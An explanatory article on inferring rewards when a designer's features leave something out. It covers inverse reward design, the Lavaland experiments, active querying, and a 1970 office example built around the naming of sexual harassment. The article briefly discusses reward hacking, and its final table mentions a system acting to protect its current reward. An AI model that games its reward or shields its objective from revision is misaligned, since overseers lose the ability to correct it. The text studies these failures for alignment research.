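# Reward inference that allows for considerations missing from the designer's features

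## What it means for a consideration to be missing

Reward inference is the estimation of what people want from evidence such as demonstrations, corrections or choices, so that an artificial agent can act on the estimate instead of a goal that a programmer has written out in full. The agent usually bases its estimate on a fixed list of measurable features that a designer chose beforehand, such as distance, speed or terrain type. Anything the designer left off the list has no effect on what the agent does, however much people care about it. Since the late 2010s, researchers have proposed remedies that let the agent ask for a new feature, penalise it for changing its surroundings, or have it assume the worst and hand difficult decisions to a person. How well a remedy works depends on what kind of consideration is missing, and the hardest kind to handle is one that nobody has yet put into words.

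### Rewards, features and weights

An agent is any system that chooses actions; Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, simply call all of them robots. Its reward function is a rule that gives a number to each state or course of action, and the agent tries to make the total as large as possible. Much of the work on reward inference gives the rule a linear form:

r = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ

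Each φ is a feature, a measurable aspect of the situation. Each w is a weight, a number that sets how much its feature adds to or subtracts from the reward.

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup of coffee across a table with a laptop on it. Let φ₁ be the length of the path in metres, with weight −1, and φ₂ the number of seconds the cup spends above the laptop, with weight −5. The direct path is 2 metres long and crosses the laptop for 3 seconds, so its reward is −2 − 15 = −17. A 3-metre detour that avoids the laptop has a reward of −3, so the robot takes the detour. If the designer leaves out φ₂, the direct path's reward becomes −2 and the detour's stays at −3. The robot then carries the coffee over the laptop, and nothing in the calculation shows that a feature is missing.

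The proxy reward is the function the designer writes down or trains. The true reward is the function that would capture everything the designer or the people affected care about. Here the two differ by one term.

### Learning a reward from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning the agent observes behaviour that it takes to be roughly optimal and works backwards to the reward function behind it. The Bayesian version starts from a prior, a probability for each candidate set of weights before any evidence comes in. It then multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed behaviour if those weights were the right ones. The result, rescaled to sum to one, is the posterior:

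P(w | D) ∝ P(D | w) P(w)

D is the data. A common likelihood assumes that a person chooses a path with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its reward, so people mostly choose good paths but sometimes choose worse ones.

In the cup example, suppose the robot considers two candidate rewards, one that depends only on path length and one that also depends on the laptop, with the weights given above. The robot starts 90% confident in the length-only candidate. A person then guides the arm along the detour. She would choose the detour over the direct path about 27% of the time if only length mattered, and almost always if the laptop mattered too. The probability of the laptop candidate therefore rises from 10% to 29% after one demonstration, 61% after a second, and 85% after a third.

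But suppose the person was steering the arm away from her own face and happened to be sitting beside the laptop. No candidate includes her face, so that explanation has a prior of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by the likelihood of any number of demonstrations. The same three demonstrations still raise the laptop candidate to 85%, so the robot becomes confident in the wrong explanation. If someone moves the laptop to the other end of the table, the arm will swing straight past the person's face.

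The agent's hypothesis space is the set of reward functions to which it gives nonzero probability. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Dragan and colleagues, 2018) describes much the same failure in a robot that a person pushes away from her body. Tracking uncertainty doesn't prevent this failure, because the agent is uncertain only about which hypothesis is correct, not about whether any of them is. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extends the criticism to Bayesian methods generally, including those that treat a designer's proxy reward as evidence.

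A finite feature list limits the hypothesis space in a way that no choice of weights can fix. If two courses of action have identical feature values, then w·φ is identical for both, whatever w is. Replacing the weighted sum with a large neural network doesn't remove this limit, since the network receives the same inputs for both and must return the same output. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem in terms of function spaces, where a full description of human preferences might need infinitely many basis functions and a finite set of features includes only some of them.

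The designer could instead drop the list and let the reward depend directly on the raw state, meaning everything the sensors deliver, as many recent systems do. But Bobu and colleagues point out that a great many reward functions then fit the same demonstrations. The robot might conclude from one careful trip with the cup that the person wants it upright, or that the person likes curved paths. It needs large and varied data to rule out the wrong explanations, and it can behave very badly in situations unlike the demonstrations. The raw state also leaves out anything the sensors don't detect.

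### Four grades of missing consideration

"Missing" therefore covers several conditions, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Grade | Definition | With the coffee-carrying robot |
|---|---|---|
| Untested | It has a feature, but the evidence carries no information about its weight | The list includes distance to the laptop, but the person paid no attention to it while demonstrating |
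| Unlabelled | It has no feature of its own but shows in the raw observations | A cat asleep on the table appears in the camera image, and no feature measures distance to it |
| Unrepresented | No reward function in the hypothesis space can express it | The motor wakes a baby next door, and the robot has no microphone |
| Unarticulated | No person yet has a concept or a word for it, whether or not its effects can be observed | People feel ill at ease near the arm in a way that nobody has been able to describe |

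Untested considerations are the easiest to handle. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) models a demonstrator who attends to some features more than others. It gives each feature an attention level that multiplies its weight. When attention to a feature is near zero, its weight has almost no effect on the likelihood, so every value fits the data about equally well. The robot cannot tell whether the person was indifferent to the laptop or was just paying attention to the cup. To find neglected features, Merker and colleagues use the fact that the features people attend to vary much less from one demonstration to the next than the ones they neglect. The robot picks out the neglected features that seem relevant to the task and asks for demonstrations that address them.

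Their later paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the extra demonstrations with choices between two trajectories. It resets the prior on neglected features to flat, which makes questions about those features the most informative. In simulation, this beat standard preference learning by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. Both methods start from a given list of candidate features. The robot can ask about the laptop because a person or language model has already put "distance to the laptop" on that list.

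An unlabelled consideration has no such phrase to put in the question, but it does produce a signal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a version of their test in which the designer had no indicator for lava but the robot's raw readings differed on it. A consideration like this is also unrepresented if the agent's rewards can refer only to the listed features. The cat is unrepresented in such an agent, but it becomes expressible if rewards can depend on the camera image.

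Sometimes the person acts on information that was never recorded. A nurse may change a treatment because the patient looks frightened, while the record holds only blood pressure and dose. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each recorded trajectory one hidden variable that represents all the relevant information missing from the record. The method estimates how much might be missing without trying to reconstruct it. The more that might be missing, the more cautious we should be about conclusions drawn from the records.

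The unarticulated grade differs in kind from the others because it describes what people understand, not how the agent is equipped. An unarticulated consideration may or may not leave clear traces in the sensor data. Either way, a person can't make the usual repair of noticing the gap and naming the missing feature, because the person doesn't know about the consideration either. Economists and logicians call this unawareness and have built formal theories of it. Someone who is unaware of a possibility doesn't have it in mind at all, which is different from thinking it improbable.

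### An office in 1970

It is difficult to give a present-day example of something nobody can describe, so this hypothetical one is set in 1970. A system assigns clerical staff to offices at a large American employer. Its conscientious designer lists typing speed, hours, pay, commute, and even lighting and ventilation as features. The system also reads personnel files, which record sick days, supervisors' ratings, transfer requests and resignations. No feature represents what some supervisors do to the women who work under them, which won't be called "sexual harassment" until 1975.

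The example is based on the story of Carmita Wood, which *Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (Clanchy, 2023) retells. Wood joined a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University in 1966 and five years later became its first female administrative assistant. The promotion put her in regular contact with a professor who brushed against her breasts while reaching for papers and made sexual gestures in front of her. By 1974 the stress had given her chronic arm pain that several doctors could not relieve. She applied for a transfer, did not get one, and resigned. When an official at the New York Department of Labor asked her why, she managed to say only that her reasons were personal, and the department denied her claim for unemployment benefits.

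The name came out of her attempt to overturn that decision. Baker (2005) describes in *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement* how Wood took her case to Lin Farley, who taught a course on women and work at Cornell. Farley's class had discovered the previous autumn that every woman in it had quit or lost a job at least once because men's behaviour made her too uncomfortable. Farley and her colleagues Susan Meyer and Karen Sauvigné planned a public meeting and needed a word for the posters. Blakemore (2018) writes in *Until 1975, ‘Sexual Harassment’ Was the Menace With No Name* that the group considered "coercion" and "intimidation" before settling on "sexual harassment". The meeting took place on 4 May 1975, and 275 women came.

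Wood is the philosopher Miranda Fricker's central example of hermeneutical injustice (*Powerlessness and Social Interpretation*, 2006). A person suffers this injustice when she cannot make an important experience intelligible to herself or others, partly because her group has had little share in shaping her society's concepts. Wood had only concepts that fit her experience poorly. She could say "He made me feel uncomfortable", but that did not convey to the official what had happened.

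For someone in Wood's position, the 1970 system would have had a run of medical complaints, a failed transfer request and a resignation coded "personal" to work from. Some of these records might also have been misleading. In *Speak-Out on Sexual Harassment of Women at Work* (1975), Working Women United's transcript of the meeting, a secretary named Kate Harps recalls that her boss began to fault her typing and punctuality once she stopped going out with him. A supervisor's rating is the sort of feature a designer would list. Harps eventually got a transfer to a better job and was happier in it, while the man stayed where he was. A system that scored assignments by how content people were afterwards would count her transfer as a success and learn to move the woman in such cases.

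Consulting the experts might not have helped either. Connie Korbel, who worked in Cornell's personnel department, told the same meeting that she could not remember ever having a job without sexual harassment, and that she had realised this only while listening to Farley's opening speech.

Philosophers disagree about how far Wood could understand or explain her experience. Fricker holds that she could not make sense of it even to herself. Clanchy notes that critics find this hard to reconcile with Wood's decision to seek out a feminist group, and confines the claim to Wood's exchange with the official. Rebecca Mason's *Two Kinds of Unknowing* (2011) argues that the gap lay in the dominant group's vocabulary, and that marginalised people may understand their own situation perfectly well while others fail to take up that understanding. This is a good objection, and it means the 1970 office example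 supports two versions of the test. A method may pass the milder version but fail the strict one. In the milder version, some of the women could have explained the problem if the system had reached them and taken their words seriously, while in the strict version nobody could have explained it.

### What representing concern could mean

An agent cannot assign a weight to a consideration that no one, including the agent, can specify. It can still act in ways that allow for such considerations, and a claim that a method "represents concern" for them could refer to any of three behaviours.

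The agent may act more cautiously because something may be missing. The staffing system might avoid assignments that are hard to reverse, or leave the final choice to the employee. An agent can be cautious in this way without knowing what the danger is, but it needs a standard for what is safe, and many designs treat familiar situations as safe. Harassment was a familiar part of the offices where women had always worked, so a system cautious only about new situations would have kept sending women there.

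A system may also detect evidence that its features leave something out. Dragan and colleagues have the robot estimate how relevant a person's push is to its hypotheses, and learn less from a push that none of them explains well. The staffing system could do something similar with resignations. Suppose its features predict that one employee in ten will leave each year, but six of the ten employees in one office leave. The odds of six or more leaving by chance are about 1 in 6,800, so the features probably leave something out. This works only if the problem is worse in some offices than in others. Farley told the 1975 meeting that harassment was the rule and not the exception, and Blakemore reports a survey by Meyer and Sauvigné in which more than 75% of respondents had experienced it. If most offices were like that, the system would have learned its expected resignation rate from offices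 where harassment was already driving women out, and no office would necessarily stand out. Comparing men's and women's resignations might have shown more, but someone would have had to think of making that comparison.

The remaining possibility is that the agent takes the consideration in once a person states it. Bayesian updating on a fixed feature list has no step that does this. Somebody has to enlarge the hypothesis space, give the new feature a prior and find a way to measure it. When sexual harassment got its name in 1975, the measurements did not exist. Farley told the meeting that there was no hard data on the issue, and the organisers handed out questionnaires to start collecting some. Wood supplied an argument for where the feature belonged. In *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation* (Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné, 1975), the press release that announced the meeting, she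 called such treatment as intolerable as poor lighting or insufficient ventilation, which the imagined designer had already listed. The feature's weight remained in dispute. Baker counts six federal district courts that issued opinions between 1974 and 1976 on whether sexual harassment was sex discrimination, and five of them ruled that it was not. In July 1977, a federal appeals court held for the first time that it was.

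## Inverse reward design and the unforeseen lava

Inverse reward design (IRD) is a way of making an agent cautious about things its designer did not foresee. The agent treats the reward function that the designer wrote as evidence about the true reward, rather than just maximising it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the method in 2017 with a story about an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to meet grass lawns and dirt paths, so her reward function favours short routes and penalises grass. Then the robot comes across lava. Alice's terrain detector has never been exposed to lava, so it gives a meaningless reading. The reward that the robot computes from that reading could be anything, so the robot may well drive into the lava.

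### Reading a reward function in context

IRD treats Alice's formula as evidence about the true reward, much as inverse reinforcement learning treats a demonstration, whereas a robot that takes the formula literally treats it as correct everywhere. Alice chose her weights with the training environment in mind, and it contained no lava. A reward function with a huge penalty for lava would have produced the same driving there as hers, so the robot can't infer what she thinks of lava from the missing penalty.

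Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the way people interpret speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The robot similarly considers what other reward functions Alice could have written, and how each would have made it behave in the training environment.

The method rests on one assumption: the better the behaviour that a proxy reward produces in the training environment, judged by the true reward, the more likely the designer is to write that proxy. Nothing follows about any other environment. As a formula:

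P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β E[w*·φ(ξ)])

Here w̃ stands for the proxy weights, w* for the true weights and M̃ for the training environment. ξ is a trajectory, the whole course the robot takes, and φ(ξ) gives its feature totals. E is the average over the trajectories the robot would take in M̃ if it were trying to maximise the proxy. β sets how well the designer chooses a proxy. When β is zero she picks one at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best one.

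Bayes' rule turns this around to give a probability for each candidate w:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)

The term φ̃ gives the average feature totals that the proxy produces in training. The normalising constant Z̃(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy Alice could have written, so that the probabilities of her possible choices add up to one.

The normalizing constant may be the only part of the likelihood that distinguishes the candidate rewards. For example, suppose a training map has two routes to the target, one across 4 grass cells and the other along 6 dirt cells. Each dirt cell has a reward of −1. The robot thinks the true reward for each grass cell is equally likely to be −1 or −3, and Alice can write either number in her proxy. She writes −3, so the robot takes the dirt route. That route contains no grass, so its total reward is −6 under both candidates, and exp(β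 w·φ̃) is the same for both.

The robot can tell whether the true penalty for grass is 3 or 1 by considering the proxy Alice didn't write, which would have sent it over the grass. If the true penalty is 3, the grass route is worth −12, and with β = 1 Alice would write the proxy with a penalty of 3 99.8% of the time. If the true penalty is 1, the grass route is worth −4, which is better than the dirt route, so she would write that proxy only 12% of the time. The probability that the true penalty is 3 therefore rises from 50% to 89%. With a much more error-prone designer, at β = 0.1, it rises only to 59%.

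We can extend the example by giving every proxy and every candidate a lava weight of −10, 0 or +10. The training map has no lava, so this weight doesn't change any route or make any proxy better or worse than another. The robot's probabilities for the true lava weight therefore stay at one third each, even if Alice's proxy explicitly gives lava a weight of zero.

In larger problems the robot cannot compute Z̃(w) exactly, because it would have to solve a planning problem for every possible proxy, and there are far too many. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first draws a sample of proxies, plans with each in the training environment, and adds up the results. They found that it helped to add a term for the best behaviour under the candidate w.

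The second approximation replaces the sum over proxies with one over trajectories:

Z(w) = (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

With this constant, IRD becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on invented data. The robot works out how it would behave in training under Alice's proxy, then infers her reward as if she had demonstrated that behaviour β times. The more it trusts her as a designer, the larger β is.

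### Crossing the lava

Suppose the robot must now choose between two routes. One crosses 3 dirt cells and 1 lava cell, and the other avoids the lava by crossing 8 dirt cells. Each dirt cell still gives a reward of −1, and the lava weight is still −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability.

| Lava weight | Across the lava | Around it |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −13 | −8 |
| 0 | −3 | −8 |
| +10 | +7 | −8 |
| Average | −3 | −8 |
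| Worst case | −13 | −8 |

A robot that maximises its expected reward drives across, since −3 is better than −8. Averaging over any set of reward functions gives the same plan as using one reward function with the average weights, so the robot discards all the uncertainty it had preserved when it plans this way. A robot that plans for the worst case compares −13 with −8 and goes around.

The worst-case planner goes around the lava only because some hypothesis makes lava worse than −5. If the prior had allowed lava weights of only −4, 0 and +4, the worst case for crossing would have been −7, and the planner would have driven across too. Whoever chooses the prior's range therefore limits how heavily the planner can penalize something unforeseen.

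The robot must also be able to detect that the cell is different. If lava has no feature and doesn't affect the observations that the reward depends on, the cell adds nothing to any route's reward. Crossing is then worth −3 under every hypothesis, so even the most pessimistic planner crosses. IRD with worst-case planning therefore lets the robot be careful about what the earlier table calls an untested consideration, but not about an unrepresented one.

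### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world they called Lavaland, where a robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass, lava and target cells. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The maps tended to group cells of the same type together. They measured the fraction of runs in which the robot entered at least one lava cell, and compared the result with that of a robot that simply maximised the proxy.

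Two conditions give the robot a ready-made indicator for each terrain type. The side-effect condition is the one in the story. The robot has a lava indicator, but training contains no lava, so the indicator's weight could be anything. In the reward-hacking condition, the robot has two sensors, each with its own indicators for grass, dirt and target. The sensors always agree during training, but on the test maps one sensor registers lava as a target and the other registers it as grass.

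Training cannot show which sensor the reward should depend on. Suppose a target is worth 10 and a grass cell −2. A cell on which the sensors disagree is worth 10 if the first sensor is the right one and −2 if the second is. A cell that both sensors identify as a target is worth 10 either way, so the worst-case planner heads for it.

In the other two conditions, the robot saw 50 numbers for each cell instead of the indicators. The numbers were drawn at random from a distribution that depended on the terrain. Alice intended rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and had forgotten that lava might exist. In the raw-observations condition, she collected 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains and fitted a linear formula that predicted reward directly from the 50 numbers. In the classifier condition, she trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target,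 and assigned her rewards to the labels.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that, with indicators, IRD reliably avoided lava both as a side effect and as a false target. It also avoided lava with raw observations, although the robot had no indicator for lava. The geometry helps explain this. Ignoring noise, the average readings of three terrains can determine a linear reward along at most three directions in a 50-dimensional space. Lava's average reading almost certainly lies partly outside those directions, so the hypotheses can assign it different rewards, some of them very low.

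Classifier features gave worse results for every method. The literal robot did worse because the classifier has no label for lava, so it labels each lava cell as dirt, grass or target. With many lava cells on a map, there is a good chance that at least one is labelled a target, and the robot then drives towards it. IRD did worse because the proxy's behaviour in training depends on the labels, which are a non-linear function of the readings, while the robot's hypotheses are linear in the readings. The robot has to find a linear reward that reproduces the behaviour and also work out how uncertain that reward is. With raw observations, the proxy is already linear, so finding that reward is much easier.

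This result is encouraging for unlabelled considerations, but the evidence is limited. The 50 numbers differed for lava because the experimenters generated them that way. The simulated Alice also made only the kind of mistake the method is designed for, choosing a proxy that was good in training but gave no information about anything else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left tests with human designers for later work.

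### A worst case needs a zero point

Another problem with worst-case planning is that the chosen route can depend on where the lava feature's zero is set. Suppose the feature recorded the number of lava cells on a route minus one. The two routes would still differ in value by the same amount as before under every hypothesis, but the route across the lava would now have a lava reading of 0 and the route around it a reading of −1. Crossing would be worth −3 whatever the lava weight is, while going around would be worth 2, −8 or −18, depending on the weight. The worst-case planner would compare −3 with −18 and choose to cross the lava.

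Expected reward does not have this problem, because shifting a feature by a constant raises or lowers the reward of every route equally. The inference is also unaffected. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a shift multiplies the numerator and denominator of the IRD formula by the same factor, which cancels. The position of zero matters only when the planner compares the worst reward of one route with the worst reward of another, possibly under different hypotheses. The researchers therefore subtract a reference value from each reward, and they try three choices for that value.

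One reference is the robot's starting state, which gets a reward of zero under every hypothesis. When the hypotheses disagree widely about everything else, the robot tends to stay where it is. Another is the average feature totals from the training environment, which makes the robot fall back on behaviour that resembles its training. The third is different for each hypothesis:

c(w) = log ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ

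This reference value is high when the environment offers a lot of reward under w, so subtracting it measures how a route compares with the alternatives. In the lava example, with only the two routes available, the worst case for crossing becomes about −5. The worst case for going around becomes −15, because the detour misses out on 15 points if lava is worth +10. The planner therefore crosses the lava, even though it is meant to be cautious, because this kind of reference counts a missed opportunity as a loss.

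In a preliminary comparison of planners, the training reference worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which usually let the robot find a route similar to those it knew. They expect the best choice of reference to depend on the situation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a related method, rescaling the proxy reward so that its average is zero under a reference policy.

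The comparison also covered how often the planner takes its minimum. It can look for the one hypothesis that is worst for a whole trajectory, or it can take a fresh minimum at every step:

- Whole trajectory: choose ξ to maximise min_w w·φ(ξ)
- Each step: choose ξ to maximise Σₜ min_w w·φ(sₜ)

The step-by-step version is more pessimistic, because it can combine the worst parts of several hypotheses. It also proved much more robust. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because the planner uses a limited number of hypotheses sampled from the posterior. Suppose a route crosses lava and a second unfamiliar terrain, and each independently has a one-in-three chance of being worth −10. Only one hypothesis in nine makes both terrible. A sample of 10 hypotheses will miss that combination 31% of the time, and the whole-trajectory planner will then underestimate the danger. The step-by-step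 planner can use a different bad hypothesis for each terrain, so it misses one or both dangers only about 3% of the time.

Setting zero at the training average makes familiar behaviour count as safe, which is the weakness that the imagined 1970 staffing system exposed. With IRD, the system would go further and treat the women's usual assignments as evidence that harassment did little harm. Suppose the system's personnel files allow some hypothesis to express the harm. The designer's proxy, which omits the harm, sends a typist to an office that it scores 2 points higher than the alternative. The harm there subtracts either 0 or 10 points from the true reward. Under the IRD model with β = 1, the probability that the designer would write such a proxy is 88% if the harm subtracts nothing and 0.03% if it subtracts 10 points. Starting from even odds, the system would put the probability of serious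 harm at about 1 in 2,600.

The designer was unaware of the harm, but the formula cannot distinguish this from her judging the harm acceptable. IRD protects against what was absent from training, but it treats anything that was present in training and went unnoticed as something the designer approved. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the designer, which treats her errors as independent slips, is simple, and they mention systematic bias as a subject for further study.

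### A pot of gold and the colour red

The same caution that keeps the robot out of lava also keeps it away from anything else it has not seen, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. In the lava calculation, the unknown cell was as likely to be worth +10 as −10, but the worst-case planner ignored the possibility of +10. A robot that plans this way in a varied environment could avoid nearly everything, which would make it much less useful to people.

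IRD is also limited by its hypothesis space. *Inverse Reward Design* says the method cannot be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. If the robot saw terrain as RGB values (the red, green and blue intensities of a pixel), probably no linear reward would be a reasonable approximation.

The colours in the paper's drawings show how badly this can go. The target is yellow, grass is green, dirt is brown and lava is red. On a screen, yellow is red plus green, so if the reward is a weighted sum of the red, green and blue intensities, the reward for red must equal the reward for yellow minus the reward for green. With Alice's values of +1 for the target and −0.2 for grass, lava comes out at +1.2. Every linear reward that fits the familiar terrain gives lava this same value, so a worst-case planner has no disagreement to respond to, and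 the robot would be certain that lava is better than the target. The camera can detect lava, but no reward of this form can make lava bad while still getting grass and the target right.

A richer hypothesis space would fix this particular fault but would require more computation. Inference in the experiments already required solving a planning problem repeatedly, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name as the main obstacle to using IRD in more complex environments.

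### Letting the agent ask

A robot that avoids both lava and gold could do better by asking the designer which is which, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such follow-up questions to be key to using the method well. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) worked out how an agent might choose its questions. In the paper's example, Alice is shopping for flights. She wants a low price, but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a red-eye, a flight with an overnight leg. Her first proxy penalises only price, and the agent picks a $6 flight. She adds a penalty for stops, the agent picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she thinks she has finished. Because the agent never wrongly picked a red-eye in training, she doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise them.

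Ordinary IRD doesn't help here, because Alice's final proxy shows only which flight is best in the training set. Mindermann and colleagues have the agent offer her two reward functions that both ignore stops. One would book the $6 flight and the other a daytime flight for $8. She wants neither but prefers the second, so the agent learns that avoiding an overnight leg matters more to her than saving $2. Such questions reveal how she ranks options she would never choose. Asking her to pick the best of five reward functions has five possible answers, while a series of paired comparisons can distinguish all 120 rankings.

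The agent picks the question with the largest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | true reward)]

H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. The first term favours questions whose answer the agent cannot predict. The second subtracts any unpredictability that would remain if the agent knew the true reward, so the agent doesn't waste a question on two options that Alice finds equally good. Learning from small questions also takes little computation, because the normalising constant covers only the few reward functions on offer, and the agent can work out their behaviour in advance.

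Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated people on a set of 100 flights and on a 10 × 10 navigation grid. They measured regret, the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent achieved, in environments it had not seen. Full IRD gave lower regret at first, but randomly chosen small questions did better after as few as five answers. Choosing the questions for information gain helped further. In another experiment, the true reward depended on combinations of features. An agent that wrongly assumed a simple weighted sum became very sure of its estimate but still did badly in new environments, showing the same false confidence as the robot with the coffee cup.

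None of this helps with the lava, which did not appear in training. Red-eye flights were in the training set, so a question about them could change what the agent booked there. Mindermann and colleagues state that their method cannot infer the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, and they suggest designing new environments that include it.

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, do something close to that. They observe that engineers rarely write a reward function just once. An engineer tests a car, finds a road layout where it misbehaves, revises the reward and tests again. In He and Dragan's method, the agent looks for the troublesome layouts instead. As in IRD, it treats each version of the reward as evidence that is reliable only in the environments the designer had seen when she wrote it. It then searches a large collection of simulated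 environments for the one where her next revision would be most informative, shows it to her, and updates on what she writes.

The test was a simplified driving task in which an autonomous car had to merge into the leftmost lane. Six features described the car's speed, control effort, lane position, and distance from other cars, obstacles and the edges of the road. With simulated designers, the method reduced regret faster than showing them random environments or the ones that looked hardest. Crowding was a poor guide to where a reward function would fail. In one environment the agent proposed, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles.

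He and Dragan also ran the task with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, one of the few tests of these ideas on people actually designing rewards. The experts revised their rewards over four rounds. There was no known true reward to compare with, so the researchers counted violations of seven criteria, such as colliding, stopping or leaving the road. Rewards designed with the agent's help led to the fewest violations. But in some of the environments that the experts rated as the clearest failures, the car broke none of the seven rules. In several of these, it narrowly avoided a collision. An expert could see that something was wrong without having written a rule against it beforehand.

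That is a real advance on asking about a fixed list, because a person may recognise bad behaviour that she could not have described in advance. She may then add a feature for it, and He and Dragan explain what the agent should do when she does. It goes back to every earlier version of the reward, works out how the car would have behaved under it in the environments of the time, and measures that behaviour on the new feature. It then recomputes the posterior with the extra weight included:

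P(w | w̃₁…w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w) ∏ᵢ exp(β w·φ̃ᵢ) / Z̃(w)

This supplies the step that Bayesian updating on a fixed list lacks, as long as a person provides the feature. How a robot might learn a new feature for itself is a separate problem. However, the recalculation is flawed for features that the designer has only just thought of, because it assumes she was already judging the earlier versions by them. Suppose an early reward made the car pass close to cyclists, and she didn't object because she hadn't yet thought about them. The formula counts this as evidence that she doesn't mind. An agent could avoid the mistake by ignoring what the old versions imply about the new feature's weight, but it would have to know when she became aware of the issue.

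The search is also limited to what the simulator contains. He and Dragan generate environments by varying where the vehicles and obstacles start, and they warn that if the real world is drastically different, the robot may still fail in ways nobody anticipated. The agent can propose an unusual arrangement of traffic cones, but it can propose lava only if someone has already programmed it into the simulator.

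One way round this is to ask the questions after deployment, about whatever the robot meets. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), a single-author preprint, describes an agent that collects environments from use into batches, asks a person to compare reward functions in each environment, and carries what it has learned into the next batch. Until it knows more, it plans either for the lowest reward in a sample or for the average minus a penalty for variance. Liampas introduced new features in successive batches of a 12 × 12 grid world and reports that the agent adapted to them quickly. The new features still came with an entry in the feature vector and a weight to learn, so the agent did not have to discover them. The batches let the agent ask about lava after seeing it, provided its caution has kept it out of the lava until then.

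### The idea since 2025

The recent work closest to IRD shares its premises more than its algorithm. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also treats a reward as an imperfect proxy, whether a person wrote it or a system learned it from human feedback. Its agent learns less from a reward where the proxy is likely to be far from the true reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that once the true reward is fixed, the proxy is independent of the environment. IRD instead assumes that the proxy depends on the environment the designer had in mind, and the robot uses this dependence to infer where to distrust the proxy.

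The technical obstacle of repeated planning has also shrunk. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a distribution over rewards from demonstrations without solving a planning problem for each candidate. Their method learns a distribution over Q-values instead. A Q-value is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes a given action now and acts optimally from then on. The immediate reward follows from the Q-values in one step:

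R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ discounts later rewards. The method avoids the reverse calculation, from rewards to Q-values, which is the computationally demanding part. Bajgar and colleagues applied it to grid worlds, a simulated lunar lander, highway driving and two Atari games, and describe it as the first Bayesian method of its kind to learn from raw pixels. It learns from demonstrations rather than a written reward, but IRD's second approximation converts a proxy into pretend demonstrations, so the method could in principle be combined with IRD.

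A neural network that takes in pixels does not have to value red as yellow minus green, which removes the fault in the RGB example, but the network is still not guaranteed to be uncertain about lava. Bajgar and colleagues note that training shapes their distribution only where there are data, while uncertainty is most useful in states the expert never visited. They recommend adding data from such states, for example by letting the learning agent explore. If a robot has never been near lava, someone would first have to collect data there.

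## Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Inverse reward design treats a missing feature as a slip by the designer. Economists and legal scholars expect every contract to have gaps, however carefully the parties draft it. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) apply this view to reward functions. They argue that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for the gaps as well as try to close them.

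### Why contracts have gaps

In economics, a principal gives a task to an agent, who carries it out. A complete contingent contract is an enforceable agreement that sets the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Under such a contract, the action that earns the agent the most reward is always the one the principal wants. The true reward function would likewise give an AI system the most reward for the action its designer wants.

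Real contracts fall short even when they look complete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It has no exception for a hurricane that destroys the crop, and as written it obliges the buyer to pay for rotten peas. They match the usual reasons for such gaps with reasons why reward functions go wrong:

| Why a contract is incomplete | Why a reward function is misspecified |
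|---|---|
| The parties can't think of everything | The designer can't think of everything, so the agent causes side effects |
| Drafting more terms costs too much | More engineering costs too much |
| Nobody can describe the event clearly or prove it to a court | Nobody knows how to make a system learn the reward |
| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more | The designer plans to revise the reward |
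| The parties expect a court to fill the gap | The designer expects a third party to fill the gap |
| One party gains by hiding information or keeping terms vague | The designer hides information from the system on purpose, or the system acts to protect its current reward |

An unarticulated consideration can leave a gap for two of these reasons at once. The parties don't think of it when drafting the contract, and someone who later senses a problem can't describe it in terms a court could apply.

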